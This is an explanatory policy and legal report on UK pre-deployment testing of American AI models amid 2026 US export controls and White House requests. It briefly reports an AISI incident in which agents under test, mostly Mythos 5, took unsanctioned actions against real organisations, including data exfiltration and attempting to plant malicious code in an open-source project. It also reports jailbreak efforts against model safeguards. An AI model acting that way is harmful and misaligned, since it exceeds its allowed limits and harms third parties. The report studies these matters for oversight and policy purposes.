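# Can international pre-deployment testing of AI models survive national restrictions on who may access them?

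## What is pre-deployment testing, and why do countries test each other's models?

Pre-deployment testing examines an AI model's capabilities and safeguards before its developer releases it. Capabilities are what the model can do, such as finding a flaw in a company's software and using it to break in. Safeguards are the training and filters that make the model refuse some of those tasks when members of the public request them. Developers test both themselves. Since late 2023, governments have also tested them through small technical institutes, which get early access to a model if its developer agrees.

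The British government founded the first of these institutes in November 2023. It is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI) and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, including former senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its job is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

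Both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the current name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain became the network's coordinator. The network works mainly on evaluation methods. In July 2026 it finished its first guidance document, on topics such as choosing benchmarks and making two evaluators' results comparable. A member that wants to examine an unreleased model still has to ask the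 developer.

### How a test runs

A test starts when the developer gives the institute access to a version of the model. This is often a checkpoint, a snapshot saved during training, and may differ from the product customers eventually get. Access can range from sending queries to the developer's servers to holding the model's weights, the learned numbers that let their holder run and alter the model.

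Testers who want to measure capabilities usually need the safeguards weakened. If a model refuses to attack a practice network, the testers do not learn whether it could have succeeded. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, as NIST explains. AISI does the same kind of testing, under what its *Incident Report* (2026) calls "deliberately permissive conditions". The report covers a July test in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

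The testers then give the model tasks. The simplest hacking task is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. A harder test uses a cyber range, a simulated network of many machines, where the model must plan an attack and link dozens of steps on its own. It issues commands, reads the results and tries again until it succeeds or uses up its budget of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. To test the safeguards, the testers instead leave the protections on and try to get a dangerous answer past them.

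The institute reports its findings to its own government and to the developer, which decides what to do about them. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that publishes security advice for businesses. In the United States, CAISI runs a task force through which evaluators from several agencies give feedback.

Testing sometimes leads to substantial changes before a model is released. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them before release, according to an article from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). The effect is harder to trace for a later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November 2026, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*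 (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI released the model on 17 November, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026). The company told the *Guardian* that it launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cybersecurity help and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access, according to *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026). These sources don't establish that AISI's test caused the tightening, and the four days between the end of the test and the release left little time to act on an unwelcome result.

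AISI could not have ordered a delay in either case. It has no power to impose decisions on a company.

### Why a foreign tester needs American consent

AISI also has no power to demand access to a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it relies on developers' goodwill, and that only legislation would change this. The developers whose goodwill matters most are American. Nearly all the leading closed models, whose weights are kept private, come from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American parent company.

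Anyone can download open-weight models and test them without asking permission, but these models lag behind the leading closed ones. In a 2026 comparison of hacking ability, AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute that tested only open-weight models would be studying risks that closed models had already posed months before.

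In April 2024 the British and American AI Safety Institutes, as both were then known, signed a memorandum under which they would test models jointly, share research and model access, and exchange staff. That August the American institute announced its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk. The two institutes then jointly tested a model from each company before deployment, publishing their evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and of OpenAI's o1 in December.

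It is unclear whether the 2024 memorandum of understanding still governs the partnership. Both institutes have new names, and CAISI has renegotiated its agreements with developers to fit the Trump administration's priorities. The two still work together, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI and so is not a disinterested source, described the relationship to CEPA as "very robust" and credited the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing arrangement among the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. But a strong relationship does not create a legal right, and the memorandum is a statement of intent rather than a treaty.

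Each institute gets access to models through separate voluntary agreements with each developer. AISI has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, which meant that every major American developer had agreed to voluntary testing by its own government, as Tom's Hardware reported. An American developer that shows a model to CAISI is not required to show it to AISI.

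### What a second tester adds

Britain has two reasons to test a model even if the developer and CAISI have already tested it. First, British ministers have to prepare for models that people in Britain will use, or that attackers will use against them. Without their own tester, ministers would depend on the company's claims and on whatever the US government chose to share from assessments that may be secret. Second, different testers build different tests, and AISI's hacking tests of 2026 show how much those differences can matter.

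The first case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April and judged too dangerous for general release. According to CEPA, AISI was the only non-American body that Anthropic allowed to assess the model's safety. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results on two simulated attacks. The Last Ones, an attack on a corporate network, has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment.

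Anthropic then gave AISI a newer checkpoint, which solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be partly luck, since each checkpoint had only ten attempts. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence, because a single completion is enough to show that the model can do it. AISI concluded that capability can jump between versions of nominally the same model. A test report on one checkpoint may therefore be out of date by the time the developer releases another.

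AISI describes its April work on Mythos Preview as pre-deployment testing. It is less clear whether its May results also count. The research group Epoch AI distinguishes an early internal version of the model from a much stronger one that Anthropic gave to selected partners through its Project Glasswing programme. According to The Decoder, the checkpoint in AISI's May results also went to partners. The general public did not receive it, and it is unclear whether AISI tested it before or after the partners got it.

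Both ranges were easier to attack because they had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and because the attacker started with a foothold inside the network. AISI said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system, and it began building a harder test.

The result was Zero Energy, a cyber range that simulates the network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, explains that AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in its earlier ranges but planted none in this one. Models could therefore get in only through a weakness the builders had missed.

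GPT-6.2 Astra found a way in on all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so on all 11 runs that finished; an infrastructure fault cut the twelfth short. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 in computing costs per solution, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI reported that both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen any model do in its ranges before.

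The November test runs of GPT-6.2 Astra took place before its release. OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Mathrubhumi, 2026), but Constantin does not say when that model was tested, so its runs may have come after the unveiling. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been on the market since July, served as a comparison.

Three features of the test somewhat weaken its results. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the figures do not measure what a member of the public could do with either Astra. A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, though it gave them no login credentials. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, so, as Thesis9 notes, the test cannot show whether a model would escape detection on a live network.

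Even so, the exercise gave the British government independent evidence that it could not have got from OpenAI's paperwork. OpenAI had already rated both Astra models "Critical" for hacking, the top tier of its safety policy. One criterion for that tier is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal. AISI checked this on a network that OpenAI had not built, and its results supported the rating. This shows that a foreign institute can run a demanding test of its own, and that the NCSC can warn British organisations using evidence gathered by British officials. It does not prove that AISI catches things that CAISI misses.

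### Export control, classification and clearance

All of this testing depended on the developers' consent. In 2026 the United States government hindered it twice, first with an export-control order and then with an informal request, and reversed itself both times. In this report, a restricted model is one that a government order, a government request or the developer's own choice keeps from some or all foreigners. Whether an ally can test a restricted model depends on different kinds of rules, which are easy to confuse.

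An export control is a rule that forbids anyone to send a particular item abroad, or release it to a foreigner, without government permission, called an export licence. The item may be a machine, software or technical knowledge, and often belongs to a private company that can sell it freely at home. The authorities consider what the item is, where it is going and who will use it.

A government classifies information when it decides that disclosing it would damage national security. It marks the information with a level, such as Secret or Top Secret, and limits who may see it. A security clearance is a finding that a person may be trusted with classified information up to a given level. The holder also needs a job-related reason to see any particular information at that level.

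An American developer might need an export licence before showing an unclassified model to a tester at AISI, even if she holds a high British clearance. Her clearance allows her to see British secrets, but it does not lift American export controls on the model. The developer's American engineers could work on the same model without any clearance. Export controls and secrecy rules can also apply to the same test. CAISI's agreements with developers provide for testing in classified environments, where officials may ask an ordinary commercial model questions that contain state secrets.

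## How did the United States restrict foreign access to AI models in 2026?

The first American restriction of 2026 was an export control on two models already on sale, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic released them on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could buy access to Fable 5, but smaller AI systems called classifiers monitored each session. When they flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older model answered it. Mythos 5 did not have the hacking safeguards, and at first Anthropic offered it only to the vetted partners in Project Glasswing, who already had Mythos Preview.

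AISI had examined the model before the launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), AISI, the US government and several private firms spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards in search of a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks. Nobody found one, but Anthropic wrote in its launch post that AISI had made progress towards one in a brief initial testing window. It credited no other outside tester with such progress. Anthropic did not mention a separate AISI test of Mythos 5's hacking ability before launch, though testing Fable 5 also tests the model that underlies both.

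### The order of 12 June

Three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it, until further notice, to get an individual licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (Bloomberg, 2026). Lawyers call this an is-informed letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a named activity.

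The licence requirement applied to the United Kingdom as well as China, and it also covered deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. The law treats such a release as an export to that person's country. Anthropic's foreign employees therefore lost access along with its foreign customers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that foreign governments lost access too.

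Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

The administration's reasons came out piecemeal. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) adds that officials thought some partners that had received Mythos were too closely linked to China. The officials reportedly had a South Korean telecommunications provider in mind.

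Anthropic, however, understood the order to be about a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic tried the same task on its own older models and on competitors' models, and all of them, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic was defending its own product, but outsiders with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison because the other models were publicly available.

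In July, Congress asked about the evidence for the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, replied that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his own bureau had done the analysis, he said such work was handled elsewhere in the department and pointed to NIST, S&P Global reported. Yet according to Anthropic, NIST's researchers at CAISI judged Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, because strong safeguards on Fable 5 would not stop a hostile government from misusing Mythos 5, which lacked them.

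### Did Britain ask for an exemption?

The *Telegraph* reported that Keir Starmer's government spent the following weekend lobbying the White House to restore British access. A source close to President Trump told the newspaper there was "zero chance" of an exemption for Britain, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The British government denied asking for one.

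Britain did not get an exemption, and the public evidence does not settle whether it asked for one. The reported refusal comes from one anonymous person on the American side, but a government that had failed to win an exemption would have a motive to deny asking. The Next Web reported that insiders expected Trump to lift the restriction for every country at once, and he eventually did. Leaders at the G7 summit that month discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most capable models, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

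### Who was in Annex A?

Lutnick first loosened the order on 26 June, in a second letter. He dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for the organisations listed in the letter's Annex A, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes the wording and notes that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed under the full restriction, so for four days Mythos 5 was easier to export even though it had fewer safeguards.

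Annex A probably contained no allied government body. Semafor, which broke the story, counted more than 100 approved US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Anthropic described the recipients as "a set of US organizations". Chatham House, a British think tank, also wrote that all of them were American, though it may have been relying on Anthropic's description. None of the three published the annex, so it could still list a foreign organization. But Semafor also reported that foreign governments did not yet know when they would get access, which would be odd if some of them were on the list.

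Under the second letter, access depended on a person's employer. A British engineer at a company listed in Annex A could use Mythos 5, but Anthropic needed a licence to give it to an equally qualified British engineer at AISI. The passage that Axios quotes refers only to "entities" and does not require them to be American, so Lutnick could apparently have given AISI access by adding it to the annex.

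### The withdrawal, and AISI's access in the meantime

On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also promised the US government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, staff to work beside the government's evaluators, and computing power for their tests. It announced no matching promises to allied institutes.

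Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to the American organisations approved on 26 June, although it no longer needed a licence to export the model. It said it was still coordinating with the government about its other Glasswing partners, at home and abroad. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not begin testing Mythos 5 until 10 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

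Neither Anthropic nor AISI appears to have said publicly whether AISI lost access to the models. Under the wording of the order, it should have, since Anthropic would have needed a licence to give either model to a British official from 12 to 30 June. Anthropic also announced no exception for testers when it suspended the models.

AISI certainly had Mythos 5 by late July. AISI disclosed in its incident report that on 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems during a hacking test. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions by agents in the test, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Ticong points out that AISI was allowed to test Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had restricted the model to selected American organisations. Anthropic evidently treated a foreign government tester differently from an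 ordinary foreign customer.

### Why did AISI not get Mythos 5.1?

Anthropic did not give AISI the next version, Mythos 5.1, before its launch. On 1 September it released Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations and Fable 5.1 to the public. According to The Next Web, the *Financial Times* reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute until after release, and that comparable American organisations did get access.

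AISI could still study Fable 5.1, which runs on the same underlying model, but only after release and with the safeguards on, like any other customer. Testing that late can still find problems, but the developer can no longer fix them before the public gets the model. AISI had been used to much more access. Ticong recounts that in September 2025 Anthropic described giving government researchers systems at several stages of development, versions it never sold, and internal security information. Anthropic changed its defences in response to their findings.

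Anthropic did not explain its decision publicly. The *Financial Times* reported that British officials saw the company as falling into line with the Trump administration. Another possible motive is the July incident, in which an agent in AISI's test tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. Anthropic afterwards paused some external hacking evaluations. Ticong describes the incident alongside the decision but offers no evidence that one led to the other. Anthropic did not stop all outside testing, as it credits METR, an American research organisation, with external testing of the September models. However, METR tested whether the models could speed up AI research, so its work does not rule out a pause on hacking tests.

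OpenAI was still cooperating with AISI. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). If the US government already wanted to keep AISI away from all new American models, OpenAI either did not know or had not complied.

Observers disagreed about whether the decision would set a pattern. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called it "just the start of what is to come" and argued that Britain could not base its AI strategy on AISI's access for more than another two years. The Next Web wrote that Anthropic's decision might apply to only one model, and that the company's next major launch would show whether it was a policy.

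### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cybersecurity policy office. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. Both companies declined to comment, and the White House did not reply to either outlet.

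The request put American testers ahead of AISI but did not permanently bar AISI from testing. Going second can still prevent AISI from testing a model before deployment. If the American tests finish the day before launch, AISI has no time to run its own unless the developer agrees to delay the release.

A senior American official told Politico that testing at home first was "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", with the aim of securing American systems before partners got the models. It is unclear whether earlier launches followed this policy. AISI and the US government both tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its June release, and AISI tested GPT-6 Astra only weeks before the official spoke. The official's claim is true only if American testers finished first both times, and neither developer says in the accounts above that they did.

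It is also unclear which models the request affected. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to it so far, citing the company's withholding of Mythos 5.1. But the published accounts do not date the request, so Anthropic may have made that decision before the White House asked. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects the request to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September. The article says Anthropic had now declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month. But its source is Politico's report of the request, which does not prove that either company withheld these three models from AISI.

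Officials had reason to expect that a request would work. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, reportedly at the government's request, according to Chatham House. OpenAI complained that such reviews were not sustainable, Axios reported, but it complied with this one.

### What has AISI tested since the reversal?

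The White House dropped its September request within weeks. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that American developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. The next day the Straits Times published the news in a Reuters story, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which had no immediate comment from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic.

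The November launches are better evidence that the policy had changed. OpenAI gave AISI early access to GPT-6.2 Astra, which led to the Zero Energy results.

Anthropic launched slightly earlier, releasing Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. They are again a single model with different safeguards. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, published two days later, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the model's system card, the long safety report that developers usually publish with a new model. His contents list includes a section called "UK AISI Testing", so AISI very probably had the model before release. The section's number places it in the card's chapter on alignment, which concerns whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and hacking has a separate chapter. The heading is therefore good evidence that Anthropic resumed pre-deployment testing with AISI, but not that AISI repeated its hacking tests.

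Both companies that received the White House request were therefore working with AISI again within about a month of the reported reversal. American testers may still have tested first. It is also unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1, which has since been replaced.

### Orders, requests and developers' choices

These restrictions had similar effects on AISI, but different people had the power to lift them. The June order was binding, and Anthropic complied within hours even though it thought the order was mistaken. If AISI had asked for Mythos 5 on 13 June, Anthropic would have needed a licence to provide it, even if it had been willing. Only the American government could remove that obstacle, by granting the licence, adding AISI to Annex A or withdrawing the order. An ally can at least read an order to learn what the government has forbidden and where to apply for permission.

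An informal request leaves an ally with fewer options than a formal rule would. No report describes a legal penalty for ignoring the September request, so OpenAI and Anthropic were apparently free to refuse. But the government had shut down Anthropic's best models by letter three months earlier and could send another. AISI had no licence to apply for and no published rule to challenge. British officials could only press the White House to withdraw the request or the companies to risk refusing it.

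Developers also restrict models on their own judgment. In April, Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release but still gave the model to AISI. It could have refused, and AISI would then have had no access even with the US government's permission.

Outsiders cannot always tell which kind of restriction is at work. At the June launch, before any order, Anthropic already planned to widen access to Mythos 5 "in consultation with the US government". After the order ended, it kept clearing new partners with officials although it no longer needed a licence. The withholding of Mythos 5.1 may have been Anthropic's own decision, compliance with a request that was not yet public, or an attempt to avoid another order. British officials would need to know which it was to decide whether to negotiate with Washington or with Anthropic.

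## What legal powers can keep a foreign tester away from a model?

The June order was the only restriction of 2026 for which the US government cited a law. It relied on export control, the power that affects a foreign tester most directly. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. Most of these controls work through a public list, where an exporter finds the entry that describes its product and sees which destinations need a licence. No entry described Fable 5 or Mythos 5, so Lutnick imposed a licence requirement by letter.

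### How an is-informed letter works

An is-informed letter binds a company as soon as it arrives, and BIS does not have to publish it or invite comments first. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, those letters concerned particular customers that might be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction, and often came before a broader public rule. By contrast, Lutnick's letter to Anthropic covered every foreign person in the world.

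Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the order, according to Spencer Fane (2026), a law firm that represented an Anthropic customer in a lawsuit over it. Lutnick threatened the company with criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications. But Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July that is-informed letters do not need their formal approval, S&P Global reported. The State Department, which manages relations with Britain, therefore had no guaranteed chance to object on behalf of an ally.

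Lutnick cited two provisions. One is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*. Under it, the Bureau (BIS) can require a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela, Iran, North Korea or a few other countries.

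Critics find this an odd basis for a worldwide ban. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule applies to a defined set of countries, while the order covered everyone who was not an American citizen or lawful resident. Lutnick also did not explain what military intelligence work the models would make possible. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave officials some factual basis for concern, but calls a licence requirement for every foreigner, whatever the country or use, unprecedented.

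The government has a partial answer, because the rule covers "diversion" of an item as well as direct supply, so the first recipient does not have to be in China or Russia. A customer in a friendly country might pass its access on or lose it to a spy. Officials reportedly worried about a South Korean company for a similar reason. The argument is much harder to make about AISI, a civilian body in the government of a close ally. A power over "specific exports" also seems to require a reason that fits each kind of recipient, which Lutnick did not give.

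The choice of rule also affects an institute's chances of getting a licence. BIS reviews applications under § 744.22 with a presumption of denial, which makes sense for exports to Russian military intelligence. The rule sets no gentler standard for allies, so an application to show Mythos 5 to AISI would have started with the same presumption.

The other provision, the U.S. Code's *Requirements to Identify and Control the Export of Emerging and Foundational Technologies* (2023), sets up a process in which several agencies identify new technologies that are essential to national security, and the public can comment. Commerce then controls the export of those technologies, and can use interim measures such as telling one company that it needs a licence.

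It is disputed whether Commerce may impose the interim measure before anyone has gone through the process. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick whether he had gone through it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler later testified that the order had received no interagency review and had not needed one. But he was talking about how BIS issues letters, and the statute allows interim controls only on technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", the part that requires the process. The government could fairly reply that an interim control is useless in practice if it has to wait for months of public comment, but the statute's wording favours the critics.

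An allied tester would have a stronger case under this second provision. When Commerce decides how strict a control should be, it must consider who will use the technology and for what. British officials could at least argue that a government safety test is a different use from a hacking campaign.

### Does answering a prompt export the model?

Both provisions apply only if there is something to export. The central legal dispute about the June order is whether there is, and a foreign tester's position depends heavily on the answer.

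The definition of an export in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) includes "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". It also includes a deemed export, which means "releasing or otherwise transferring 'technology' or source code (but not object code)" to a foreigner inside the country. Source code is the version of a program that people write and read, while object code is the version that a computer runs.

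To stop AISI staff in London from sending questions to a model on a server in Virginia, officials would have to show that something controlled was leaving the United States. If a British tester worked at the developer's office in San Francisco instead, officials would have to show that the developer was releasing technology or source code to her. That release would count as an export to the country that had most recently given her citizenship or permanent residency.

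It is hard to show that testing a hosted model releases controlled technology, because the tester only exchanges text with the model and the weights stay on the developer's servers. Under *§ 734.15 Release*, a rule of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a release happens when a foreigner inspects an item in a way that "reveals" technology or source code, or when someone passes these on in speech or writing. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release. A user of Fable 5 never sees its weights, architecture or source code, so Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a conversation with the model as a release.

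BIS had long taken a similar view of cloud computing. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it concluded that remote use of software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown reports that companies relied widely on these opinions and that BIS still had them on its website in June 2026, when Lutnick treated remote use of a model as requiring a licence.

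The government's best counterargument is probably distillation, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains a second model on the answers. The second model can gain much of the first one's ability without its builder ever seeing the original weights. If enough answers can substitute for the weights, supplying answers might amount to releasing the model. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities this way.

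Fear of distillation may also have been one of the real motives for the order. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. The report had a single source, and Anthropic said nobody had raised the issue with the company.

Harvard Law Review responds to the distillation argument by comparing a model's answers to object code. A skilled programmer can, slowly and with difficulty, work backwards from object code to something like the source code, but the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. By that reasoning, a model's answers are not a release merely because someone could use them to train a copy.

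This analogy helps the tester in San Francisco more than the one in London, because the exception for object code appears only in the definition of a deemed export. Sending a controlled program abroad is an export whether it is source code or object code. A better reply, for a tester in either city, is that distillation takes a huge number of answers, collected to train a copy, whereas AISI collects answers to measure the model. A developer that was still worried could limit how many questions AISI asked. The distillation argument might justify controls on a customer that collects answers in bulk, but it is a poor reason to keep out a government tester.

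Rozenshtein raises a different theory, that a model's individual answers are the export. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If a model explained how to build a controlled hacking tool, the explanation might count as technology, and the developer would plainly be releasing it to whoever asked. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick did not rely on this theory. He required a licence for the two models, not for particular answers, and identified no controlled item that the answers would help to make.

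This theory could cause AISI more trouble than the distillation argument if the government adopted it. AISI runs its hacking tests with the safeguards off, to draw out dangerous answers. A developer might then need a licence for those tests, even though ordinary customers could use the model without one because the safeguards block dangerous requests. Tests of whether a model deceives its users would rarely produce such answers.

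The export rules do not apply to software that its owner has already distributed widely. According to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly also have relied on this exception. The exception would not help with pre-deployment testing, because a model that the public has not yet received can hardly qualify.

### Would Congress settle the question?

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to items under its export rules. The bill was still pending at the end of June, according to Mayer Brown. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein see the bill as a sign that BIS does not already have this power, since Congress would otherwise have no need to grant it. The bill is some evidence of that, but not strong evidence, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power they think an agency already has.

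The act would weaken a foreign tester's legal position, because a developer that wanted to give AISI remote access could no longer argue that the law does not cover a conversation with a model. However, as Mayer Brown describes it, the act would authorise controls without imposing any on AI models, so BIS would still have to add models to its list or write to a developer before a tester in London needed a licence.

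### Why are weights different?

The government's legal authority is clearer when a developer hands over a model's weights, because a copy sent to London crosses a border in the ordinary sense. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export control, and according to the Harvard Law Review, giving a foreigner access to them is probably a release. The developer could not avoid export controls by storing an encrypted copy in London and sending the key later. Using "access information", such as a password or decryption key, to release technology requires the same permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security as exporting it.

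In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added an entry for model weights to the US export control list and capped exports of AI chips to many countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, arguing that it "stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown describes what followed as a policy of not enforcing the rule, while Harvard Law Review describes it as a rescission. In either case, the entry does not currently stop a developer from sending weights to an ally, though an is-informed letter still could.

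If the government controlled only weights, AISI could still test models by sending them questions. The control might affect the developer's own staff more. Rozenshtein points out that it would cover foreign researchers who work with the weights, including some of the people a company needs to fix the problems that worry the government.

BIS could also write a public rule for the most capable models. Mayer Brown suggests using a holding category on the control list, with technical thresholds that apply to every developer. British officials would then know in advance which models needed a licence, though AISI would not be guaranteed access.

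A lot would then depend on where BIS set the thresholds. Hoefer contrasts restricting a model only if it gives adversaries an ability they could not get elsewhere with restricting any model that has a sensitive ability. Under the first approach, restrictions would be fairly rare, but officials would need to know what every rival model can do. The second is easier to administer and could cover nearly every leading model. Its defenders make the serious argument that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. But allies would lose access to far more models, including many whose abilities hostile governments could already get elsewhere.

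### Has a court ruled on the order?

No court has decided whether the June order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order, which it said had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the company argued the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main law behind American sanctions.

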